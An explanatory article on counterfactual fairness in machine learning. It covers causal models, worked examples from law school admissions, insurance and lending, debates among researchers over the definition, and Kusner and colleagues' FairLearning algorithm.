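# Counterfactual fairness and causal inference beyond the observed data

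## Causal models, counterfactuals and group fairness measures

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether an applicant will do well at law school. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They define a prediction about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group, such as another race or sex. Earlier work on fairness in machine learning had mostly compared predictions across groups or between similar people. Kusner and colleagues used causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what happens when something changes, or what would have happened had it been different. Nobody observes the same person in two groups, so a claim about how someone would have fared in another group depends on a model of how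 group membership affects a person's other characteristics.

Kusner and colleagues' main example uses a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. The survey recorded each student's entrance exam score, grade-point average before law school and average first-year grade. A school wants to predict the first-year grade from the other two measures. But exam scores and earlier grades may themselves reflect unequal treatment, and if they do, a model that relies on them will reproduce that unfairness. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex bias all three measures, including the first-year grade.

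Below, A stands for the protected attribute (here, race or sex), X for the person's other features, Y for the outcome, and Ŷ for the prediction of Y.

### Four measures of fairness

The simplest thing a school can do is leave race and sex out of the model's inputs. This is called fairness through unawareness, and it often achieves little because other features carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call such features redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For example, a model with no field for race can still recover much of that information from home addresses.

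Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Hardt and colleagues repeat two older criticisms of it. First, a school could satisfy parity by choosing able applicants from one group and choosing carelessly from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. Second, if the groups succeed at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y).

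Their own proposal, equality of opportunity, restricts the comparison to people whose outcome was good: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). Among students who do well in the first year, the model must have predicted success at the same rate in each group. A perfect predictor always satisfies this condition, which is attractive if one trusts Y, but much less so at the law school. A student whose first-year grades suffered from unequal treatment counts as having done badly, so the condition does not cover her.

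Individual fairness compares pairs of people instead of groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires that similar people receive similar treatment. It assumes a distance d(i, j) between any two people, which is small when they are alike for the task at hand. The classifier gives person i probabilities M(i) over the possible decisions, and the difference between M(i) and M(j) may not exceed d(i, j). What counts as fair therefore depends on the distance. Dwork and colleagues expect it to come from outside, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organization, and they concede that justifying it is among the hardest parts of their framework. They also allow adjusted distances, and mention admissions offices that add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups before comparing applicants.

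None of these conditions depends on why the groups differ. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this against their own measure with two invented scenarios, which can be read as two lenders. At the first lender, an applicant's financial record is related to group only through repayment, and the most accurate score adds a term for the group or for a stand-in, such as the language spoken at home. At the second, repayment depends on income alone, incomes differ between groups, and the most accurate score is income. Adding a term for the group looks like profiling, while scoring on income does not, or does so less plainly. Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have exactly the same joint distribution at both lenders. Any measure computed from those three quantities, including demographic parity and equality of opportunity, is therefore the same for both. Unawareness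 doesn't distinguish them either, since the first lender can leave out the group and use the stand-in. Individual fairness could distinguish them, but only if whoever defined the distance between applicants had already settled the causal question.

### Structural causal models

To reason about what caused a group difference one needs some way of writing causes down, and most of this literature uses the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build it from these parts:

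- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables that the model explains, such as test scores and grades;
- one equation for each explained variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and of background variables;
- a probability distribution over U.

The background variables, U, account for whatever makes students in the same group differ. All the randomness in a population is in U, because once U has a value, the equations determine everything else about the person. In the model, a particular value of U therefore amounts to a particular individual.

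A causal graph is the same model without the equations. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly causes. If both A and U influence the test score X, the graph contains A → X ← U. A descendant of A is any variable reachable from A by following arrows forward, so X is a descendant of A here and U is not. Most of the model's assumptions are expressed by the missing arrows. Nobody would dispute leaving out an arrow from X to A, since test scores do not cause race, but leaving out an arrow from A to Y requires the much stronger assumption that race has no direct effect on Y.

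Definitions differ on whether the background variables must be independent of one another. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) assumes they are independent. Bareinboim and colleagues allow any dependence among them, which lets their models represent an unmeasured common cause.

An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pearl writes setting the group A to 1 as do(A = 1). Intervening this way differs from selecting the people who already have A = 1, because those people may differ from everyone else in ways that A did not cause.

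### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

Suppose that test scores follow the equation X = 10A + U, where A is the applicant's group (0 or 1) and U covers everything else that goes into a score. Members of group 1 get ten extra points regardless of U. An applicant in group 0 who scored 60 has U = 60, so she would have scored 70 in group 1.

1. Infer the background variables from what is known about her. Since 60 = 10 × 0 + U, her U is 60. The technical name for this step is abduction.
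2. Change the group. Set A to 1 and keep U at 60, because U is not a descendant of A.
3. Recompute the rest. Her score would have been 10 × 1 + 60 = 70.

Another applicant, in group 1, also scored 60. His U is 50, and in group 0 he would have scored 50. The two applicants have the same score but, if the equation is right, quite different backgrounds. Kusner and colleagues stress that comparing two such people differs from comparing one person with that person's counterfactual self. A prediction that copies X would move from 60 to 70 if the first applicant's group changed, but a prediction that uses only U would stay the same, as counterfactual fairness requires. An admissions office that adds ten points to every score from group 0 is in effect acting on this equation.

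Abduction can return a range of possible values for U instead of a single number. Suppose the school learns only whether an applicant passed, the pass mark is 60, and U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 in both groups. If an applicant in group 0 failed, the school can infer only that her U is below 60. In group 1 she would have passed with a U of 50 or more, so the chance that she would have passed is 10 in 60, or one in six. In the general procedure that Kusner and colleagues state, the evidence about a person gives a probability distribution over U, and the last step applies the altered equations to that distribution.

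The abduction step makes a large difference to the answer. Without it, the calculation gives only the overall pass rate under do(A = 1), which is one half. That figure is correct for the population but not for an applicant already known to have failed.

### Three kinds of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into association, intervention and counterfactuals. In the law school example, an association question is whether applicants in group 1 tend to score higher. An intervention question is what the scores would look like if everyone's group were set to 1. A counterfactual question is whether a particular applicant who failed would have passed in the other group. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* adds that intervention questions are typically about outcomes still to come,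 while counterfactual questions are about events that have already happened.

Bareinboim and colleagues follow an invented drug through all three levels, and their example shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, compared with 70 percent of those who don't. Among the other patients, none who take it survive, compared with 30 percent of those who don't.

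| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many patients survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74 percent and 32 percent |
| How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25 percent and 40 percent |
| Of the patients who went without it and died, how many would have lived had they taken it? | About 2 percent |

The drug looks good in the records because most of the people who take it are resistant. A policy of giving it to everyone would be harmful. It would have made almost no difference to the untreated patients who died, since nearly all of them lacked resistance.

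The rows differ in the data they require. Ordinary hospital records are enough for the 74 and 32 percent. The 25 and 40 percent could come from a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. They can sometimes come from records too, but only with added assumptions about what causes what. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. No experiment can provide the 2 percent in the last row, because the patients in question are dead and a trial on other patients would not observe any one of them both with and without the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues can compute it only because they wrote the equations themselves.

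Pearl makes the same point about trials in general, and concludes that answering a counterfactual question requires structural equations or known properties of them. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every causal model, data from one level leave questions at the next level open. Some statisticians are more sceptical. Philip Dawid, whom Bareinboim and colleagues cite, has questioned whether counterfactual claims of this sort mean anything. Both difficulties apply to counterfactual fairness, because it is a condition at the third level.

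### Identification, support and overlap

In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) imagine a system that decides which teachers to fire. The protected attribute is whether a teacher's class started the year at a low or a high level. The system fires 5.8 percent of the teachers in each group, so demographic parity holds exactly.

Neighborhood spoils the comparison. Half the schools are in rich neighborhoods and half in poor ones, and neighborhood affects both how a class starts and whom the system fires:

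| Neighborhood | Fired, low-starting class | Fired, high-starting class | Share of classes that start low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 25 percent | 6.75 percent | 20 percent |
| Poor | 1 percent | 2 percent | 80 percent |

Makhlouf and colleagues calculate the effect of an intervention by averaging the firing rates in the two kinds of neighborhood with equal weight. The system would fire 13 percent of teachers if they all had low-starting classes and about 4.4 percent if they all had high-starting classes, even though the two rates are equal in the raw data.

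A quantity is identified if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. The 13 percent is identified, given the assumption that neighborhood is the only common cause of class level and firing. Makhlouf and colleagues also state that a quantity is not identified if two models have the same causal graph and data distribution but yield different values for it. More data of the same kind does not help, because both models fit any amount of it.

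Support is the set of values, or combinations of values, that occur in a population. If nobody in group 0 scores above 80, then a score of 85 lies outside the support of group 0, even if it is common in group 1.

Overlap, also called positivity, requires that people of every group occur at each relevant combination of the other variables, so that P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every group a and every relevant x. The teacher example satisfies it, since a fifth of the classes in rich neighborhoods start low. If none did, there would be no data to estimate the 25 percent in the table. That figure could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and the overall figure of 13 percent could be anything from 0.5 to 50.5 percent. An analyst who wanted a single number would have to extrapolate, perhaps by assuming that the 1 percent rate from poor neighborhoods also holds in rich ones. The estimate would then be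 1 percent for low-starting classes against 4.4 percent for high-starting ones, and the bias would appear reversed.

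## The definition of counterfactual fairness

Consider an applicant in group a whose other features are x. Let Ŷ(a, U) stand for her prediction when her group is a and her background variables are U, and Ŷ(a', U) for her prediction with the same background variables in group a'. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every such x and a,

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a', U) = y | X = x, A = a)

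for every prediction y and for any value a' attainable by A.

The evidence to the right of the bar is the applicant's actual features and group. It is the same on both sides, and the abduction step uses it. Conditioning on her features doesn't hold them fixed when her group is changed. For an applicant who scored 60 in group 0, both sides condition on that score and group, but the prediction on the right-hand side uses the 70 she would have scored in group 1. The left-hand side is the prediction she actually gets, because setting her group to its actual value changes nothing.

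U has the same distribution on both sides of the equation, so any difference between them comes from A. When the evidence leaves U uncertain, the equation compares two distributions of the prediction. The applicant known only to have failed would have had a one in six chance of passing in group 1. A predictor that repeats the pass or fail result gives "pass" a probability of zero on the left and one in six on the right, so it is unfair to her.

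The equation has to hold for every other group, so with five racial categories it must hold for all four that are not the person's own. "Attainable" applies only to the group, so the definition does not require that anyone in group a' actually have the features that the change of group produces.

Counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy. Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a coin flip satisfies the definition. Ricardo Silva co-wrote the 2017 paper, and this note responds to several critics. A more useful way to satisfy the definition is to predict only from variables that are not descendants of A, because changing a person's group does not change those variables. A predictor can also use descendants of A if their dependence on A cancels in the final prediction.

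### Equal distributions and equal predictions

Kusner and colleagues also state a stricter version, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability one:

P(Ŷ(a, U) = Ŷ(a', U) | X = x, A = a) = 1.

The two versions differ if, say, a lender adds random noise to every score and draws the noise separately for the counterfactual. The actual and counterfactual scores then have the same distribution but almost never match. Kusner and colleagues kept the weaker version, partly because they doubt that adding such noise is unfair. Silva thinks the cases where the two versions differ have no practical use.

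For most deployed systems, the choice between the versions makes no difference. If a lender computes scores from the recorded X and A by a fixed formula, then X and A determine the actual score, and the left-hand side of the definition puts all its probability on one number. The definition requires the right-hand side to do the same, so the two scores agree with probability one. Kusner and colleagues say that the versions coincide whenever the prediction is a deterministic function of U and X. This holds for their own training algorithm, which uses only features that A does not affect, but not in general. Suppose U is 1 or 2 with equal probability, X is a copy of A, and the rule approves people with U = 1 and X = 0 or with U = 2 and X = 1. Half of each group is approved, so the distributions match, but a change of group would reverse the decision for every person. A real lender could not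 apply this rule because it doesn't observe U.

Researchers disagree about what U means in the definition. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, take it to mean a particular individual. Once the individual is fixed, the probabilities and the conditioning on X and A are unnecessary, and the definition requires equal predictions for every value of U. They show that if U is dropped from the formula, the definition only requires the individual differences to average to zero, weighted by the probability of each value of U given X and A. *FairPFN* (2025), which introduces a model for making predictions from tabular data causally fair, adopts the individual reading. Silva answers that the capital letter marks a random variable and that he intended the averaged formula. He considered leaving U out but kept it because it points to the abduction step. He still calls the criterion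 individual because it compares the same people under two groups. When the predictor is a fixed formula in X and A, both readings give the same verdict, except in cases of probability zero.

The choice does matter in some recent work. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) infers only part of a person's background from the data and draws the remaining noise afresh for the counterfactual. For example, a distracting neighbor who spoiled a student's homework need not exist in the counterfactual. Separate draws generally produce different predictions, so only their distributions can match. At the other extreme, X and A may determine U exactly, as they do when U is added to the effect of A. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) proves that each person then has a single counterfactual, so the criterion reduces to comparing two numbers.

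### The red car

Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that sets premiums by predicting accidents, Y. Aggressive drivers, those with a high U, have more accidents and also prefer red cars, X. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents. Kusner and colleagues work this out in symbols. To put numbers on it, let

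X = 2A + U and Y = 3U,

with half the drivers in each group, which gives A a variance of 0.25. U has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in both groups.

Suppose the insurer leaves race out and regresses Y on X alone. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 3 and the variance is 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2, so the slope is 1.5. The intercept is zero, so the insurer quotes 1.5X. A driver in group 1 with U = 1 has X = 3 and gets a quote of 4.5. In group 0 she would have had X = 1 and a quote of 1.5. Her true value of Y is 3 in both cases.

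Now suppose the insurer regresses Y on both X and A. Since U = X − 2A, the outcome is exactly 3X − 6A, and least squares finds that formula. The driver's quote is 9 − 6 = 3 in group 1 and 3 − 0 = 3 in group 0. The term −6A cancels what her group adds to 3X, leaving 3U.

Leaving out race made the premiums unfair, although neither group was more dangerous than the other. A liking for red cars is weaker evidence of aggression in group 1, where it is common for other reasons, and a formula without A cannot adjust for that. Fairness through unawareness therefore does something worse here than let old bias through, because it creates a disparity that is not present in the accidents. The fair formula uses race, though only to cancel its effect. This may be legally awkward, because Plečko and Bareinboim describe the doctrine of disparate treatment as prohibiting the use of the protected attribute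 in a decision.

Including A works here because A has no effect on Y, but it does not work in general. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a university predicts its students' success after graduation. Gender discrimination affects both their grades, X, and their later success, which adds an arrow from A to Y. In a third example, a city predicts arrests. Race affects where people live, X, because housing is segregated, and where they live affects whether they are arrested, because some neighborhoods are policed more heavily. The effect of location on arrests adds an arrow from X to Y.

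The table shows what least squares returns in each case for someone with U = 1. X is still 2A + U, and the new arrows have simple coefficients.

| Example | Equation for Y | Regression on X and A | Prediction in group 1 | Prediction in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 3U | 3X − 6A | 3 | 3 |
| University | 3U + 2A | 3X − 4A | 5 | 3 |
| Policing | 3U + X | 4X − 6A | 6 | 4 |

In the last two rows the regression reproduces the effect of A on Y, so the method that was fair for the insurer is unfair for the university and the city. These coefficients follow from substituting X − 2A for U. The coefficients in the supplement to the 2017 paper are different and would make the coefficient on U equal to 2 in both examples instead of 3 and 4. They must be wrong, because Y is an exact linear function of X and A, which least squares fits without error. The supplement's conclusion that both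 predictors are unfair is still correct.

A fair predictor for the university exists, but it is less accurate. The best linear predictor that uses only U is 3U + 1, where the 1 is the average benefit from A across both groups. In the recorded variables, this is 3X − 6A + 1. It is 1 too low for everyone in group 1 and 1 too high for everyone in group 0. Whether these differences count as errors depends on whether one trusts Y as a measure. In the city's data, for example, Y records arrests, so people who broke the law without being caught count as zeros.

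### Individual and average effects

A counterfactually fair predictor can give different predictions to two people with identical features, such as the two applicants who both scored 60. Kusner and colleagues use the equation X = A + U and a prediction proportional to U, say 10U. If two people both have X = 5, the one in group A = 0 has U = 5 and a prediction of 50, and the one in group A = 1 has U = 4 and a prediction of 40. An auditor might call this gap of 10 discrimination, but neither person's prediction would change if their group were different.

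The auditor's comparison corresponds to the difference between E[Ŷ | do(A = 0), X = 5] and E[Ŷ | do(A = 1), X = 5]. Silva objects to calling this difference the effect of A on anyone, because the same person would not have X = 5 in both groups. The conflict with individual fairness is also milder if the distance between people depends on U instead of X, because the two people the auditor compares are then not alike, and people who are alike get the same prediction.

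This defense depends on whether the assumed equation for X is correct. In terms of the data, the predictor is 10(X − A). If the group actually had no effect on X, a person with X = 5 would have that value in either group, but the predictor would give 50 in group 0 and 40 in group 1. The gap of 10 would then penalize people in group 1 instead of correcting a disadvantage.

A weaker definition would avoid equations for individuals by requiring only that the average prediction be the same under both interventions, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a')). Kusner and colleagues reject it as too weak. A lender could satisfy it by approving half of its applicants only if they were men and the other half only if they were women. The approval rate would be 50 percent under either intervention, but sex would decide every case. An analyst might reply that, in the case at hand, the equal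 averages reflect equal treatment of individuals. Kusner and colleagues answer that this is itself a counterfactual claim, and that it is better to state such claims openly.

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, call a slightly more general form of the weaker condition population fairness. They compare it with Definition 5 (the 2017 definition) and a "strong" version that requires identical predictions for every value of U. Population fairness has the advantage of requiring no assumption about how one person's features in the two groups relate to each other. When nothing in the graph causes A, it is the same as demographic parity, which anyone can check in the data. Nobody can verify the condition that protects individuals. Plečko and Meinshausen's own method adjusts features by assuming that people keep their rank within their group. If that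 assumption is wrong, the individual guarantee fails but the population guarantee still holds.

### Fair and unfair paths

Definition 5 concerns the total effect of A, so it can be satisfied when effects along different paths cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of a startup where women perform one unit better than men on average, but the executive who sets salaries pays men one unit more for the same work. With A = 1 for men, performance is X = −A + U₁ and salary is Y = A + X + U₂. Substituting for X gives Y = U₁ + U₂. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries satisfy counterfactual fairness, even though she earns less than a man who performs as well as she does.

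Silva objects that these salaries are an existing outcome, whereas he and his coauthors meant the criterion for building predictions. He adds that someone who thinks performance should count, including the part of it that gender affects, should not use the total-effect version. This is a reasonable account of the definition's purpose, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, and anyone who uses Definition 5 to audit a pay system could miss direct discrimination of this kind.

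The alternative is to decide first which effects of A are unfair. Kusner and colleagues describe a version of the definition that does this in their supplement, using the example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Men got in at a higher rate than women, and Plečko and Bareinboim put the difference at 14 percent. But women tended to apply to departments that rejected more of their applicants, and the association between sex and admission disappears among applicants to the same department.

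Let A be sex, X the choice of department and Y admission. If the only arrows are A → X → Y, sex affects admission only through the choice of department. Kusner and colleagues would accept the resulting gap if the choice is under the applicant's control, and suggest that sex might then not need protection. If there is also an arrow A → Y, representing discrimination by the people who decide, sex does need protection, but the path through X may still be acceptable.

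In the path-dependent version, the modeler lists the paths from A to Y that count as unfair. Let R be the features that lie on none of those paths, and r the applicant's actual values for them. The predictor is fair if

P(Ŷ(a, r, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a', r, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all y and a'. The features in R keep their actual values while the group changes, and everything else responds to the change as before. If R is empty, this is Definition 5.

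In the Berkeley example, R contains the department. Under Definition 5, we must ask which department a woman would have chosen if she were a man. If she would have chosen a less selective one, a predictor that relies on the department's admission rate is unfair. Under the path-dependent version, she applies to the same department in the actual and counterfactual worlds, so the same predictor is fair.

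Silva describes a case in which a feature Z depends on A both directly and through another feature X, and only the direct effect is unfair. A predictor may then use the recorded value of X and the values Z would take in each group if X kept that recorded value. He compares this to overriding the protected attribute in a job application but letting the change affect only some of the other contents. He warns that such schemes are much easier to define than to carry out.

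The data cannot determine which paths are fair. Kusner and colleagues treat the choice of department as an act of free will that overrides whatever cultural conditions led to it. A reader who thinks girls were steered away from certain subjects will disagree. Plečko and Meinshausen would exempt department choice only if one argues that everybody is free to make it. They note that the same feature can deserve different treatment in different settings. An athletics program may not want to favor men for their physical strength, while an employer hiring for heavy manual work may have good reason to consider it.

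### Whether causes of the protected attribute need protection

If A contains only a person's own race, the mother's race is not a descendant of A, because the person's race depends on the mother's. A predictor may therefore use the mother's race and still be counterfactually fair. This looks like a loophole, since the mother's race reveals a good deal about the person's.

Kusner and colleagues discussed this example in 2017 and wrote that the definition allows the use of such a variable. They argued that if this seems counterintuitive, the problem is the choice of protected attributes, and that one should typically expect the set A to include the causes of its own members. This property is called ancestral closure.

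Later researchers treated the passage as a condition of the method. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, call closure "an explicit requirement" and adopt it throughout. Their definition is also broader than the 2017 passage, because it excludes any unobserved cause that A shares with another variable. If the background variables are also independent, A is unconfounded. In the law school example, the male applicants, had they been born female, would then have had the same distribution of grades and test scores as the actual female applicants. Fawkes and colleagues find this hard to believe, and much of their criticism of counterfactual fairness builds on that doubt.

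Plečko and Bareinboim read the passage similarly and consider the requirement far too stringent, since an analyst would have to measure every ancestor of every protected attribute. They also think it rules out associations that exist in real data. Race is associated with both age and sex in COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, and sex is associated with age and race in Adult, a dataset from the United States census. Unmeasured common causes may explain some of these associations, and a model with closure cannot include such causes.

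*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) also cites the passage, to justify assuming that nothing in the graph causes A. For example, if religion is protected and place of origin influences religion, then place of origin belongs in A too. Under this assumption, an analyst who knows only some of the arrow directions can still tell which features are descendants of A, and can achieve counterfactual fairness as if the whole graph were known.

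Silva replies that closure was never a fundamental property of the criterion. The paragraph came out of a discussion with reviewers at the conference where he and his coauthors first submitted the paper, and he takes the blame for its confusing presentation. He says the heading should have made clear that predictors may use ancestors of A. The example was meant to show how drawing a causal graph can lead someone to reconsider which attributes to protect. If leaving a cause of A unprotected does not seem wrong in a particular case, one can do so, because the definition takes A as given.

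The 2017 paper's wording supports Silva on the main point. Definition 5 does not mention ancestors, and the passage opens by permitting their use. But "typically we should expect" is strong language for an illustration, so it is understandable that careful readers took it as a rule. Some recent work does not follow that rule. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), for example, uses a model of reoffending scores in which birthplace influences race but is not protected.

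Dropping the requirement answers the complaint that counterfactual fairness cannot accommodate causes of A, but whoever selects the protected attributes still faces a hard choice. Suppose discrimination against a man's mother kept his family poor, and a lender wants to use family wealth to predict whether he will repay. If only his own race is protected, family wealth is not a descendant of A in this model, and the lender may use it without correction. If his mother's race is also protected, family wealth becomes a descendant of A, and the lender has to remove the effect of her race from the prediction.

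## How a counterfactually fair predictor is built

Once someone has chosen the protected attributes, A, and drawn a causal graph, the graph is enough to find one kind of fair predictor. Kusner and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A.

The proof follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual. Let W be any variable that is not a descendant of A. The first step, abduction, infers the distribution of U from the person's actual features and group, so this distribution doesn't depend on the group assigned in the second step. The second step sets A to a or a'. The third step computes W from background variables and its direct causes. None of those causes can be A or a descendant of A, because W would then be a descendant too. For every value of U, W is therefore the same in both groups. A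 prediction computed only from such variables is also the same, so the two sides of the definition are equal.

The background variables U are not descendants of the protected attribute A, so any function g(U) is counterfactually fair. Most practical methods rely on this because few recorded features are non-descendants of A.

### Why few recorded features qualify

People have their race and sex from birth, so either could have influenced almost anything else a school or lender records about them. In the law school data, Kusner and colleagues consider both inputs, LSAT score and undergraduate GPA, to be biased by race and sex, which leaves no observed feature to predict from.

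Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, measured how much dropping every descendant can hurt a predictor. One of their datasets covers 395 mathematics students at two Portuguese secondary schools. The task is to predict the final grade, with sex as the protected attribute. They had no causal graph for these data, so they estimated one with an algorithm that assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, and they deleted arrows with weights below 0.1. In the resulting graph, sex affects study time, which affects the first grade of the course. They therefore had to drop the two earlier course grades, along with eight other features.

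For linear regression, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of a prediction error, rose from 2.03 to 4.17 points. This increase is more simply explained by the loss of earlier grades, which are the best predictor of the final grade. A rule that keeps only non-descendants of sex discards them entirely, however slightly sex affects them. Kim and Kim instead take the increase as a sign that performance depends heavily on sex, which seems unlikely because leaving out sex alone gave an error of 2.01. Predictions worsened much less in their data on Open University students, where the protected attribute was disability and the only other feature they had to remove was the student's highest level of education.

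### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions. Each level is stronger than the one before and lets the predictor use more of the information in X.

Level 1 uses only observed features that are not descendants of A, as Kim and Kim did with the Portuguese students. The modeler must know which features A affects but needs no equations. Silva stresses that this differs greatly from fairness through unawareness, which drops A but keeps every feature A has affected.

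At Level 2, the modeler postulates background variables, such as a student's knowledge, that partly cause the observed features. The modeler uses exam scores and grades to infer a distribution over the student's knowledge, and the predictor uses that distribution instead of the scores and grades themselves. *FairPFN* describes Level 2 as requiring an invertible model, in which background variables can be recovered from the recorded data, but the 2017 paper requires only a distribution over their possible values.

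Level 2 adds assumptions about a variable nobody has measured. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues fit such a model to 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. In the model, a single background variable, which they label criminality, influences whether officers frisked, searched or arrested the man, whether they used force and whether he had a weapon. The model assumes that this variable is independent of race. They say they use the model only as an illustration and do not claim a solid theoretical basis for it. The records do not show whether the inferred variable is criminality or something else, such as how heavily officers police a neighborhood.

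Level 3 makes the model fully deterministic. In the usual version, each feature equals a function of its direct causes plus an error term, and the error terms become the predictor's inputs. If X = 10A + U, the error is X − 10A, so the predictor receives everything in the score except the ten points attributed to group. Level 3 extracts more information from X than the other two levels.

It also makes the strongest claim about individuals. The equation contains a single U, which a person would keep in either group. Silva contrasts this with an equation whose error depends on the group, such as X = 10A + U_A, which gives each person one error for group 0 and another for group 1. If the two errors are only loosely related, an applicant who scored 60 in group 0 might have scored 50 or 90 in group 1. A predictor based on X − 10A would then treat her differently in the two groups. As long as the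 errors have the same distribution in both groups, no experiment can distinguish the two equations, because each person is observed in only one group. Kusner and colleagues agree that counterfactual assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and write that modelers should treat them as provisional conjectures.

### The FairLearning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues call their training procedure FairLearning. It needs a causal model and a set of people whose A, X and Y are known.

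1. For each person, draw m values of U from the distribution that the causal model gives for someone with those features and that group. Where no formula is available, Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method for sampling from complicated distributions, supplies the draws.
2. Replace the person's record with m copies, each containing one of the drawn values.
3. Fit a predictor g to the enlarged dataset by minimizing its average error in predicting Y. Its only inputs are U and the observed non-descendants of A.
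4. For a new person, infer the distribution of U from her features and group, and report the average of g over that distribution.

A and its descendants help to infer U, but they are not direct inputs to g. In the red car example, the first step returns a single value, U = X − 2A, and the third step gives the fair premium, 3U. The modeler can use the outcome Y to learn the causal model, but not to infer a person's U, because a new applicant's outcome is not yet known. FairLearning does not test the causal model. Kusner and colleagues regard that as a separate task with its own literature.

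### Whether the reported average is fair

Lemma 1 covers g(U), but the school does not know U. It reports an average over the values of U that fit the applicant's record, which includes scores that her group has affected. The reported number is therefore a function of X and A, and the lemma alone does not show that it is fair. To check whether it is fair, we must work out what the school would have reported from the record she would have had in the other group.

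Suppose the noise in an exam score is additive, so that X = 10A + K + e, where A is the applicant's group, K is her knowledge, e is her luck on the day of the exam, and both K and e are independent of A. The school wants to predict from K but can only compute X − 10A, which equals K + e, so it has to infer K from that sum. If the applicant had the same knowledge and the same luck in the other group, her score would shift by ten points but the sum would stay the same. The school would infer the same distribution for K and report the same average, so the guarantee of counterfactual fairness holds even though the school never learns K exactly. If her luck is redrawn in the counterfactual, the sum changes, and the two reported averages will generally differ.

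The guarantee can also fail when nothing is redrawn, even if U is a fair input and the causal model is correct. The school in the earlier example learns only whether an applicant passed, with a pass mark of 60 and U spread evenly between 0 and 100. If the school predicts U itself, it reports the average U for applicants with that result. An applicant in group 0 who failed has a U between 0 and 60, so the school reports 30. In group 1, where a U of 50 is enough to pass, she would have had a one in six chance of passing. The school would have reported 75 if she had passed, the average for a U of 50 or more, and 25 if she had failed, so its prediction would have changed with her group either way.

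Reporting a random draw of U instead of the average would not help, because the draws from her actual record never exceed 60, whereas in group 1 they could reach 100.

Kusner and colleagues note that when A and X do not determine U, the inferred distribution of U typically depends on A, and so does the averaged prediction. They attribute this to comparing different individuals, but that explanation does not cover the applicant above, who is compared only with herself. Her group affects how much the school can infer about U from her record, so changing her group changes the school's best guess about U without changing U.

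### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues had no unbiased feature for Level 1, so they tried Levels 2 and 3 on the law school survey, training on 80 percent of the students and testing on the other 20 percent.

Their Level 2 model has one background variable, knowledge (K), which follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of race and sex. The other variables depend on it as follows:

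- earlier grades are normally distributed around a weighted sum of K, race and sex;
- the exam score follows a Poisson distribution, a distribution for counts, and the logarithm of its mean is such a sum;
- the first-year grade is normally distributed around another such sum, with a variance of 1.

They inferred K for each student and predicted the first-year grade from K alone. They call this predictor Fair K. The additive argument above does not apply to Fair K because race and sex multiply the expected exam score instead of adding to it.

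The Level 3 model, called Fair Add, is simpler. It regresses earlier grades and exam scores separately on race and sex, takes the residuals (the parts that race and sex did not explain), and predicts the first-year grade from those. The errors must be independent of race and sex but can be correlated with one another.

The RMSE was 0.873 with all features, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 for Fair K and 0.918 for Fair Add. Compared with the model that used all features, the error was about 6 percent larger for Fair K and about 5 percent larger for Fair Add. Fair Add was more accurate than Fair K, as expected from its stronger assumptions.

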